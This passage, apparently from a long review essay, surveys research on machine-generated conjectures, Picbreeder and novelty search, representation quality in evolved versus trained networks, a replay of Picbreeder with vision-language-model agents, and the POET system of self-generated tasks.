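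This is the closest any of these projects comes to verifying that a concept is interesting, and it works because the list supplies the right answers. Wolf's complaint about exam questions applies here too, since the program learns to find what people already found interesting. The measure might also pick out good concepts that are not on the list, but counting rediscoveries cannot show whether it does. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) has the same limitation. It presents a system that proposes both concepts and proofs, and tests whether the system can rediscover homology, a standard way of counting the holes in a shape. The paper notes that there is "still little evidence" that AI can pose interesting questions of its own.

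### Conjectures that other mathematicians took up

Graffiti's conjectures are the clearest case of mathematicians taking up questions that a machine had written. Besides the conjecture that Chung proved, the program proposed that the number of colours needed to colour a network so that linked points differ is at most the rank (the number of independent rows) of the table that records its links. Cornelis van Nuffelen had already proposed this in 1976, so here too the program had arrived at a question that a person thought worth asking. In 1989 Noga Alon and Paul Seymour refuted it with a network that needs 32 colours and has rank 29. A weaker version turned out to be equivalent to the log-rank conjecture, a central question about how much two computers must communicate to solve a problem together. Machine-made questions have also reached today's AI systems through *Formal Conjectures* (2026),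 a collection of problems written out for Lean, which draws on both Erdős's problems and "Written on the Wall II", the conjectures of Graffiti's successor program.

A more recent example concerns deeper mathematics, but a person did more of the work. Every suitable pair of permutations has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which is important in the study of symmetry, and a network of the permutations that lie between them. In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the shape of this network determines the polynomial. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, working with the mathematician Geordie Williamson, trained a neural network to predict the polynomial from the shape. Its success suggested that the conjecture was true, and they then measured which links between permutations its predictions depended on most.

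Williamson saw in those links a way to cut the network into two parts, one of them built around a high-dimensional cube. This led to a formula for the polynomial and a new conjecture that every cut of this kind gives the same answer. If true, it would settle the old conjecture for permutations. The researchers checked it on about three million networks. Other mathematicians, including Grant Barkley and Christian Gaetz, then used such cuts to prove special cases of the old conjecture. Zeng and colleagues worked on the smallest size still open, and in 2026 OpenAI settled the whole question. Davies's neural network showed where to look, but Williamson had to see the pattern and state the conjecture, so the case fails Birch's first condition.

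## Picbreeder and novelty search: discovery without an objective

Programs that propose conjectures need some measure of quality, such as HR's hand-written rules or a language model's ratings. Kenneth Stanley suspects that any such measure can do harm when the goal is among the most ambitious. His reasons go back to Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures that he and his students at the University of Central Florida opened in August 2007.

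### Breeding pictures

Visitors to Picbreeder saw 15 pictures and clicked on the ones they liked, with no program scoring them. The site then replaced all 15 with offspring of the chosen pictures, and visitors could keep choosing for as long as they wanted.

In Picbreeder, every picture had its own small neural network, which drew it one pixel at a time (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). The network took a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and returned a colour. Each node multiplied its inputs by the weights of their connections, added the results, and applied a simple function such as a sine or a bell curve.

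A bell curve applied to x gives the same value three steps to the left of the centre as three steps to the right, so any pattern that depends on x only through that value is symmetrical. If the next node adds y, multiplies the sum by ten and takes the sine, the picture is a stack of wavy bands, each with a dip in the middle, and the left half mirrors the right. A program that picks every pixel's colour at random produces only static, because the number of possible pictures has more than a million digits and nearly all of those pictures are noise. Random networks of nodes like these draw smooth, structured shapes, but hardly ever anything recognisable.

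The site bred a picture by copying the picture's network and making small random changes, such as altering a weight or adding a node or a connection. The first networks had one hidden node and five connections, so pictures started simple and became more complicated over the generations. The site used NEAT, an algorithm Stanley had invented earlier.

Earlier breeding programs rarely got far, because people tire after 10 to 20 generations. On Picbreeder, visitors could publish a picture, and anyone else could then branch from it by breeding from a copy while the original stayed on the site. The average published picture took 20 generations in its creator's own session but had 151 generations of ancestry in total. By August 2010 the site had more than 7,500 pictures, though ten people had published over half of the top-rated ones.

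Popularity was a weak guide to which pictures would lead to other popular ones. Top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for all pictures, but most top-rated pictures had parents that were not top-rated.

Stanley once picked a picture that looked like an alien face, and several generations later it had become a racing car. According to *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), a profile published by his present employer, Lila Sciences, this surprise changed his approach to solving problems. One of Picbreeder's most famous pictures, a skull, descended from pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which people had picked simply because they liked them. Stanley calls such intermediate results stepping stones, because they lead to a later discovery without resembling it.

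### The skull as a target

*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) tests whether a computer could have found such pictures by looking for them. Woolley and Stanley chose six Picbreeder pictures as targets and ran the site's own algorithm on each, but let a program choose the parents. The program favoured the pictures that most resembled the target, comparing them pixel by pixel. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation.

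| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original network | Average connections in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | none |

The one successful run for the Eye took 4,840 generations. Its intermediate pictures all looked somewhat like an eye, while the early ancestors of the original looked nothing like one. Woolley and Stanley think that a search rewarded for resemblance adds small pieces one at a time wherever they improve the match, which would explain why even the successful networks were larger than the originals. On the hard targets, the search seems to have got stuck. In the ten Skull runs that the paper shows, the final networks had only 22 to 29 connections,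 about half as many as the original.

The program that compared the pictures does not seem to have caused the failures. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right wiring for the Simple picture, leaving the search only five weights to tune, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a better comparison would make the search do worse, because it would penalise a crescent or a dish even more for not looking like a skull.

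The experiment is weaker evidence against searching with an objective than the table suggests, because nobody on Picbreeder had set out to breed a skull. Its users found a memorable picture among thousands, and the researchers then made that picture the target. Someone who deals a hand of cards, writes it down and tries to deal it again will also fail, whatever the method. Woolley and Stanley themselves say that even a person can hardly breed the skull again from scratch. The difference in effort is also smaller than it looks, because although the skull's direct line of descent took only about 1,100 pictures, against up to 4.5 million in one automated run, Picbreeder's users had gone through about two million to produce the whole collection.

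So the experiment shows that resemblance to the skull is a bad guide to finding it, but not that a search without a target would find it. Woolley and Stanley reply that this is the wrong test, because evolution has never produced the same species twice. They would judge a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things. That standard suits someone who wants discoveries in general but is little help to someone who needs a cure for a particular disease.

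### How novelty search works

Picbreeder relied on people to choose. Stanley and his doctoral student Joel Lehman wanted a rule that a computer could apply without a target, and they came up with novelty search, which selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe it roughly like this:

1. The program creates a population of candidates, such as networks that steer a robot, and records what each one does.
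2. It gives each candidate a novelty score, which depends on how far its behaviour is from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates.
3. It adds a candidate to the archive if the score is above a threshold.
4. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce, with small random changes, and the process starts again.

The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop. The novelty score is the "sparseness" of the region around the candidate's behaviour x:

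ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest behaviours, and "dist" is a measure of difference that the researcher chooses for the task. For robots in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the squared distance between two robots' final positions.

Suppose a robot's novelty score is the average squared distance from its endpoint to the three nearest endpoints of earlier robots (k = 3). Earlier robots ended at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (6, 5). A new robot that ends at (1, 1) is at squared distances 2, 1, 2 and 41 from these points, so it scores only 1.7. A robot that ends at (6, 1) is at squared distances 37, 26, 37 and 16, so it scores 26.3. If the second robot enters the archive, later robots that end near it score lower. One that ends at (6, 2) scores 13 instead of 24.7.

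Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) argue in *Open-endedness* that novelty search differs from random search because computing novelty requires information about what earlier candidates did, which random search ignores.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley simulated a robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. A neural network had to steer it to the goal within a fixed time. They compared novelty search with a search that rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, and with one that chose parents at random. All three used NEAT, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

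| Parents chosen for | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search tested about 18,000 robots on average before solving the medium maze, while the search that rewarded closeness to the goal tested about 56,000. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than selecting robots at random.

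The trouble came from dead ends near the goal. Suppose one robot ends in such a dead end, ten units from the goal but behind a wall. Another has started along the open route, which first leads away from the goal, and ends forty units from it. The robot in the dead end scores better and has more offspring. Its offspring gather in the same corner, and any change that makes one of them leave lowers its score. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when selecting for closeness to the goal in this way is unlikely to reach it.

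Novelty search escaped the corner because each additional robot that ended there scored almost nothing for novelty. It then found the goal without rewarding progress toward it, since a closed maze has a limited number of new places to end up.

Novelty search did about as well when the researchers defined a robot's behaviour by its position at 200 points during its run instead of only at the end, although this vastly increased the number of possible behaviours. But when they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. That measure treats robots in opposite corners as identical if they are equally far from the goal, so the search can overlook a useful stepping stone that is as far from the goal as a dead end it has already found.

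### Stanley and Lehman's thesis

Stanley and Lehman later turned these results into a general argument about achievement. The technical version, in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, is that the more ambitious an objective is, the less information a search gets from measuring progress towards it. The paper's abstract also points out that natural evolution has no final goal, and that technology, mathematics and art as a whole have no single fixed goal.

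Electronic computers illustrate the argument. Engineers developed vacuum tubes to detect and amplify radio signals, and decades later others used them to build the first electronic computers. A patron in 1900 who wanted a computer and funded only inventions that resembled one would have got better mechanical calculators, not vacuum tubes.

The thesis does not apply to every goal. Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, contrast improving a golf swing with achieving one's dreams, where "objectives offer less assurance". A golfer can see whether the ball lands nearer the hole, and small improvements add up. An ambitious goal lies many steps away, and nobody can recognise the early steps by comparing them with the final result.

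RLVR avoids this trap in one respect, because a proof checker gives no credit for a nearly correct proof. But a model that never succeeds gets no guidance, and adding partial credit brings the trap back. Si and colleagues' training drove out research ideas that crashed, along with any stepping stones among them.

### Objections and replies

Searching for novelty alone can lead away from useful results. Lehman and Stanley showed this themselves by removing two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always do something new by stopping at a slightly different spot outside. They reply that rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, with 2 of 100. But that compares novelty search with only one alternative, and science has far more room than the maze for results that are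 new but uninteresting, such as the conjecture about even numbers ending in 318.

Lehman and Stanley suggest requiring each candidate to meet a minimum standard, much as every organism has to reproduce. They also accept that novelty search is poor at perfecting a solution and can be combined with an objective. The harder problem is that novel things aren't always interesting. Lehman and Stanley admit that nobody would be impressed by a robot that keeps finding new spots in a maze. In Picbreeder, users judged what was interesting. Systems that set their own tasks, such as POET and OMNI, need an automatic way to judge this, and a recent replay of Picbreeder replaces the users with AI agents.

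Lehman and Stanley built the hard maze to be deceptive, so it may prove little about problems in general. They also tested novelty search on a task they had not designed to be deceptive, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to learn to walk. Over 50 runs, the walkers that novelty search found covered 4.0 metres in 15 seconds on average, while those from a search that rewarded distance covered 2.9. The best walkers covered 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. More than 40% of the distance-guided runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. An early robot that swings its legs but falls over at once scores low on distance, although walking requires that swing.

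A better objective would also have solved the maze. If the program had rewarded robots for shortening the remaining walkable route, dead ends would have scored badly. But writing that reward requires knowing the route, and nobody knows it for ambitious problems. Novelty search also had some help, because the researchers chose to compare robots by position. Someone searching for a new branch of physics does not know which differences between ideas to count.

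The most serious objection, which also applies to Wolf's argument, is that much good science had clear objectives. James Watson and Francis Crick, for example, were looking for the structure of DNA. Stanley's distinction between modest and ambitious goals gives one answer. By 1953 the structure of DNA was only a few steps away, largely because of X-ray methods that physicists had first used on crystals such as table salt, without thinking about genes.

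Picbreeder suggests another answer. Some of its users had particular pictures in mind, and Woolley and Stanley claim only that the users had no common goal. A scientific field can work the same way if its researchers pursue different objectives and publish what they find. On this reading, the thesis is a warning to funding agencies that want every project to serve the same goal, and Watson and Crick are not a counterexample.

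The distinction is still hard to use, because people often learn that a goal was near only by reaching it. OpenAI's model, for example, refuted the unit distance conjecture with number theory that had been available for about sixty years. A defender of the thesis can rightly say that Golod and Shafarevich created this stepping stone without thinking of points on a plane, and a critic can rightly say that a system with a fixed objective found and used it. The example suggests that a search with an objective can go a long way on stepping stones that others have left, but it leaves open who will create the next ones.

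### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a position paper by Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025), uses Picbreeder to make a claim about what happens inside networks. It compares two networks that draw pictures of the skull that look identical. One evolved on Picbreeder. The other had the same architecture but started with random weights, and the researchers trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of changing weights in small steps to reduce the error.

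In networks this small, the output of every node can be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different nodes shape the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The nodes of the trained network show an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the last layer. When the researchers varied one weight at a time in the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every change only distorted the picture.

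Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea in several separate pieces, such as the two sides of a skull, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The researchers think the order of discovery explains the difference, because the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls and later changes inherited the symmetry. They hypothesise that networks trained on a fixed objective, including large language models, tend to develop such representations, and that this may limit their creativity. Similarly, someone who memorised one face dot by dot without grasping that faces are symmetrical could not imagine a new one.

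Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is much thinner. They report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate ways of counting. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They say it may have acquired a single way of counting, or may just have enough separate ones to cover every case.

A network that learns to draw one skull also has little reason to discover that skulls are symmetrical, while a language model sees an idea such as addition in countless forms. The researchers accept that enough examples might unify a representation. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the Picbreeder network started tiny and people guided its growth. Woolley and Stanley's results help a little, because NEAT also produced bloated networks when it had a target.

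Newer work from Stanley's team weakens the link with objectives. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) add a second network, a "unified factored organizer", to ordinary training. It compresses the main network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Training penalises the main network when the reconstruction is poor, which favours regular patterns. When trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, networks had more symmetrical nodes than an ordinarily trained one, though not with every random starting point, and they drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

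The team also tested the method on arithmetic. They trained a small language-model-style network to divide whole numbers modulo 97, where only remainders after division by 97 count, using half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such networks first memorise their training problems and only much later learn to solve the others, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, the typical run took 98,000 training steps to learn to solve the other problems, and the best version of the new method cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the figures were 1,255,000 and 11,000, although two of the eight runs with the new method never learned to solve them.

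So gradient descent can find regular representations while pursuing a fixed objective, as long as something penalises irregular ones. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier paper hinted that an open-ended search might be necessary. Neither paper tests whether a language model with more regular representations has better ideas.

### Open-endedness at Lila Sciences

In 2025 Stanley joined Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI-run laboratories, and set up a nine-person team that includes Lehman. The team works on open-endedness, which he defines as a search that branches out and keeps producing interesting discoveries indefinitely. Such searches are still largely an ambition. In 2017 Stanley and colleagues wrote that even the most creative evolutionary algorithms "run out of steam pretty fast".

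Lila Sciences says the team mainly invents algorithms, often quality-diversity algorithms, which look for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. A conventional search for a restaurant in San Francisco returns the highest-rated one, while a quality-diversity search returns the best one at each price in each neighbourhood. Joel Simon, a team member, also writes software that tracks the ideas language models have already suggested and prompts them for different ones. The team's methods are meant for laboratory projects, including one on new mRNA medicines and one on quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics.

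These projects have objectives, and the team seems comfortable with that. David D'Ambrosio, another former student of Stanley's, says that a "grounded goal" helps focus the research, because an algorithm that works on toy problems often relies on assumptions that fail in a laboratory. This fits the milder version of the thesis, in which people choose a general direction and the algorithm keeps many routes open. D'Ambrosio also expects people to keep checking the results and contributing ideas.

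Thomas Sheppard, who led the work on regular representations, became interested in open-endedness after an accidental discovery. As an intern at a company that made synthetic diamonds, he kept analysing a batch of samples that would have been discarded under its quality rules, and they turned out to be the ones the company needed. The profile includes no comparable find at Lila so far. Sheppard says that today's AI shows some incremental creativity, but that transformative creativity probably needs another breakthrough.

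## Picbreeder replayed with AI agents

Novelty search replaced Picbreeder's users with a formula. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, is a closer substitute because it can look at 15 pictures, pick one and give a reason. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with such models as its only users and compared their pictures with those people had bred. A replica also allows experiments that were impossible on the original site, such as changing how much the users remember.

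### How the replica works

The team kept Picbreeder's picture-drawing networks and its breeding algorithm, and copied the controls. A session goes like this:

1. The agent sees 100 pictures from the archive, which holds everything that earlier agents have published. Twenty are the top-rated pictures, 20 are the best-rated recent ones, 20 are those that agents have branched from most often, 20 are the newest, and 20 are random. The agent branches from one of them or starts with fresh random networks.
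2. It breeds pictures as Picbreeder's visitors did, choosing parents from 15 at a time. It can also change the strength of the mutations or switch between grey and colour.
3. After 20 generations it publishes one picture and gives it a title.
4. After every five publications, a fresh copy of the model, which remembers none of the sessions, rates a sample of the archive from 1 to 5. These ratings determine which pictures later agents see as top-rated.

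Ten agents worked on the same archive in parallel. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions and produced one picture per session, and the team ran each setting six times. The default agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and could see only the current step and the one before it. For comparison, the team had 9,758 pictures that people published on Picbreeder before it closed around 2016, along with each picture's full ancestry.

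At first the agents could publish at any time, and they did so almost at once, often sharing every small variation on a picture they had already judged satisfactory. The team therefore fixed each session at 20 generations. People's sessions averaged 22 generations, but half lasted 11 or fewer and the longest lasted 765.

### Four measures

Three of the four measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to pictures or phrases so that similar ones get similar numbers.

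Semantic recall is a score for how many familiar things the archive depicts. The researchers took 1,824 nouns for everyday objects, found the archive picture that best matched each noun, and combined the matches into one number. (The paper describes this number as a sum of distances, but the figures behave like an average similarity, since higher is better.)

Visual coverage measures how widely the pictures spread. It is the smallest distance at which every picture is within that distance of at least one of 100 well-separated pictures from the set, so a larger value means a wider spread. Semantic coverage is the same calculation on one-sentence captions, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for every picture.

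Tree balance measures how evenly the family tree of published pictures branches. If a picture has two children and each leads to 50 pictures, that split scores 1. If one leads to 99 and the other to one, it scores about 0.08. An archive in which most pictures descend from a few favourites therefore gets a low score.

These are the main results:

| Users | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
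|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choices throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Default agents | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| A quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
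| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

On semantic recall, the default agents closed about three quarters of the gap between random choices and the human archive. On the two coverage measures, they closed almost none of it. So they were good at steering towards recognisable objects, but their archives were hardly more varied than those built by random choices. Tree balance is harder to interpret, because random choices scored highest and most settings with personalities scored higher than people.

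### Foxes, soda cans and chrome cars

The default agents filled their archives with dozens of slight variations on a few forms, such as foxes and fishbones. They also kept branching from the same pictures, which explains their low tree balance.

Both archives contain a car, and the lineages of the two cars show the difference in style. On Picbreeder, the published ancestors went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the researchers' interactive account, lists the agents' titles for their lineage, which began with "Chrome Bird", continued with "Driver's Seat", "Dashboard View" and "Vintage Chrome", and ended with "Chrome Roadster", "Chrome Speedster" and "Chrome Streamliner". Earle and colleagues conclude that people take bigger steps between publications than agents do. Two lineages that the researchers picked can illustrate this but not prove it, and session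 length may explain part of the difference, since 29% of human sessions ran longer than the 20 generations allowed to the agents.

The agents did find a skull, in a run with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model. When the researchers varied the weights of the skull's network one at a time, most of the altered pictures still looked like skulls, whereas the same test had badly distorted the skull that Kumar and colleagues trained by gradient descent. Unlike in the human-bred network, no single weight controlled the mouth or an eye. Still, the skull's stability suggests that regular representations don't require humans to choose the pictures, although the breeding algorithm alone might account for the result.

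### Random choices

Earle and colleagues suspected that people sometimes choose on a whim, so they replaced some of the agent's selections with random ones. When a quarter of the selections were random, both coverage scores rose clearly and semantic recall stayed the same. When half or more were random, the pictures became less recognisable.

When selections during breeding were all random, and the model only chose which pictures to branch from and rated the results, a few recognisable forms still appeared. But tree balance rose only from 0.235 to 0.275. Among 100 pictures of any quality, the model still clearly favoured some to branch from.

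A random choice only crudely imitates a whim. Someone who clicks on an odd smudge has usually noticed something in it, and may then pursue it for ten generations. The program picks one of the 15 pictures with equal probability, and the agent takes over again at the next step.

### Memory

Agents with no memory published duplicates. Seeing one earlier step helped a great deal, but more memory made things worse. With ten earlier steps in view, agents in several runs produced huge numbers of nearly photorealistic soda-can lids seen from above. In one of these runs, every picture on the list of top-rated works was a soda-can lid with a perfect rating of 5, under titles such as "Pop Top" and "Aluminum Can Top". Earle and colleagues suspect that an agent that can read its own earlier reasons tends to agree with them.

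Diversity recovered when agents could see the whole session, but this setting also changed two other things. Agents could still see the archive sample when they published, and an extra instruction asked them to explain how their picture differed from the most similar one already there. The researchers think the instruction may explain the recovery. These archives also contained more abstract and noisy pictures than the default ones.

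### Personalities

Picbreeder probably had thousands of users with different tastes, while all the agents in a run were copies of one model. To vary them, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 personality traits and gave each session one at random. One agent was "a bored teenager trying to break the system boundaries", and another was looking for the visual equivalent of the smell of cinnamon.

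Using ten personalities helped little. Each played about 200 sessions, so its own earlier pictures nearly always appeared among the 100 on offer, and it kept returning to them. An agent seeking the dry red of terracotta clay produced a large set of almost identical red swatches. With 1,000 personalities, each played only about two sessions and had to build on others' pictures. This produced the best coverage in the experiment, with semantic coverage slightly above the human figure.

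That last result is weaker than it looks, because between 10% and 20% of the pictures in these archives were dense, noisy patterns, usually grey, that depict nothing. Gemini still captioned them, and meaningless patterns can get very different captions, which would raise the score. Researchers have known for a decade that evolution can produce "fooling" pictures, which a network recognises with confidence but people can't recognise. Some of the agents' traits, such as a liking for bad analogue television reception, also favoured noise.

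Another weakness of the coverage scores is that repetition barely lowers them. Adding copies of a picture doesn't change the range the radio masts need, so an archive of 1,000 different pictures scores practically the same if someone adds 1,000 copies of a soda can picture. Noise can also raise the score. The researchers suggest captioning each picture several times to see whether the captions agree, and asking people to judge the archives.

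An experiment on a much simpler choice also found that copies of one model are a poor substitute for a crowd. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models, each of which played 50 times, in a game where players choose which of six potions to learn to brew. People worked their way through the potions. GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3 32B found recipes that worked and kept repeating them, so they scored higher than people during the game but lower in a surprise test on all six potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human behaviour but still spread its choices less evenly than people did. Telling the models to act like the student participants changed little, but every copy got the same instruction, so this doesn't contradict the gain from 1,000 different instructions.

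### Newer models did worse

Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on semantic recall, and its archives were less visually interesting. It repeatedly refined a few forms, especially mushrooms. The smaller Gemini models drifted towards noise, and two open Qwen models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, produced almost only noise.

This result counts against the simple expectation that a model better at solving problems will also be better at open-ended exploration. Mishra and colleagues found something similar with mathematics problems, where reasoning models nearly equated interest with difficulty. The Picbreeder result does not establish a trend, though, because Gemini 3 Pro was a preview version and the comparison covered only 500 sessions per run.

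### Does training on verifiable tasks explain the gap?

Earle and colleagues suggest that the agents' lack of whims may come from developers tuning these models to be helpful "in domains with verifiable solutions". They don't test this, and their own experiment offers several other explanations.

The simplest explanation is the prompt. Every agent's instructions included the sentence "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects." Picbreeder's users had no such goal, and the researchers describe their own system as having no explicit objective. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company where part of the team works, adds that nobody defined what counts as progress. Stanley and Lehman's thesis predicts that an instruction like this will make an agent refine whatever already looks like an object and pass over odd shapes that might lead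 further. The chrome cars fit that prediction rather well. It would also explain why personalities helped, since many of them drew the agents towards colours, moods and textures instead. The team did not try a version without the sentence.

Another explanation is that one model chose the parents, the pictures to publish and the pictures to branch from, and also gave the ratings. Of the 100 pictures each new agent saw, 60 were there because earlier copies of the same model had favored them. A mild preference for soda cans could therefore grow until soda cans filled an archive, even if training had not made the model unusually narrow. Picbreeder's home page had the same kind of lists, but its users disagreed with each other.

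Simpler settings provide better evidence on the effect of training. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put language models into three simulated worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) and asked them to explore for up to 100 steps without any task. The score was the share of a prepared list of places, objects and possible actions that the model discovered. The team then trained two small models with RLVR to complete tasks. The score fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the science world, Qwen2.5-7B explored for an average of 63 steps before training but stopped after seven afterwards, which resembles how the Picbreeder agents published at once.

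So this training can make a model explore less, at least when the model is small and the training narrow. But Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model that has presumably had much more training of this kind, found 89.5% of the items on the list. Ye and colleagues also reversed the effect. When they rewarded exploration in about one attempt in six, Qwen3-4B's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when it could explore first. That reward requires a list of everything worth finding, which nobody could write for Picbreeder.

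*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) had models choose a series of experiments and found that allowing them to reason strengthened their bias against exploring. Reasoning models wrote about exploring in 92% of their notes, but how strongly they stated this intention did not correlate with how rare or new their choices were. The one-sentence reasons that Earle and colleagues collected from their agents may be similarly unreliable.

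RLVR may not be the stage of training that removes most of a model's diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, using versions of the open model Olmo 3 saved after each stage of its training. In the version trained to reason, imitating millions of answers by two stronger models removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the final RLVR stage restored 4%. Models that went straight from the base model to RLVR kept 93%. Mathematics was an exception in the version trained to answer directly, where RLVR alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school-level word problems. If Gemini resembles Olmo 3, its agents may have lost their diversity through imitation, before RLVR began.

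### An experiment that would separate the causes

The obvious test is to give the replica to four versions of one vision-language model: one trained only by imitation, one trained by imitation and then RLVR, one that also had training on human preferences, and one that went straight from the base model to RLVR. Each version would play under two prompts, the existing one and one that only invites the agent to pick what it likes. People would also have to play under both prompts, with the same fixed sessions, because the old archive cannot show how much the goal and the 20-generation rule narrow a human search. Human judges who don't know where the pictures came from would then rate how recognisable and how interesting they are, and a program would count near-copies.

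Earle and colleagues' suggestion would gain support if the second version repeated the same choices more often than the first under both prompts. If the first version repeated its choices just as often, imitation would be the more likely cause. If all the versions, and the people too, narrowed their choices only when told to make familiar objects, the prompt would be the cause.

The test would cost about $96,000 at Gemini's prices, less than the $150,000 the team has already spent. That covers four versions of a model, two prompts, and six runs of 2,000 sessions for each combination. It assumes roughly a dollar per session, based on the $10,000 or so the team pays for a run as large as the human archive with memory of the whole session. Getting the versions is harder. The open Qwen models produced only noise, and we could learn nothing about their training by comparing versions that all fail.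 The test needs a model at least as capable as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only the developers of such models have the intermediate versions.

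## Systems that set their own tasks, from POET to self-play in language models

The agents in the Picbreeder replica chose which pictures to breed, but the researchers had set the task by telling them to aim for familiar objects. Other systems invent their own tasks. A program can check fairly easily whether a new task is the right difficulty for a learner, and several teams have rewarded models for writing tasks that pass this check. It is much harder to check whether a task is worth doing.

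### POET

Wang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues at Uber's AI laboratory (2019) asked in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* whether an algorithm could generate problems while solving them. The problems were two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground, and the solvers were simulated two-legged walkers, each controlled by a small neural network. A walker earned points for moving forward and lost 100 for falling, which also ended the attempt. It solved a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points.

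POET started with one flat course and one untrained walker. It then repeated these steps:

1. It copied courses whose walkers scored at least 200 and randomly changed the obstacles, for example by making the gaps a little wider.
2. It tried a walker on each new course and threw out every course on which the score was below 50 or above 300. Among the rest, it favoured the courses that differed most from earlier ones, as novelty search does.
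3. It gave each new course its own walker. When there were more than 20 courses, it retired the oldest.
4. It improved each walker on its own course by testing 512 slightly altered copies of its network and shifting the weights towards the copies that did well.
5. From time to time it tried the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor did better than the resident, the visitor's network replaced the resident's.

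The limits in step 2 keep the courses at the edge of what the walkers can do. A walker that scores below 50 has made little progress on the course. A trained walker can score more than 300 on flat ground, so a walker that scores that high on a course has little left to learn from it.

Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers from scratch on five courses that POET had invented and solved, using the same optimiser and making five attempts at each course. The best scores were between 13.6 and 39.6, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The new walkers had learned to move forward and then stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle, because standing still carried no penalty and falling lost them 100 points. Lehman and Stanley's maze robots got stuck in dead ends near the goal for a similar reason.

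A fairer comparison for POET is a curriculum that gets harder in small steps. Wang and colleagues built one that began on flat ground and raised the difficulty towards that of a chosen POET course whenever the walker was ready. Walkers trained this way could often solve the easiest group of POET's courses but fell well short on the harder ones. The hardest group had stumps, gaps and roughness at least 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in a standard benchmark.

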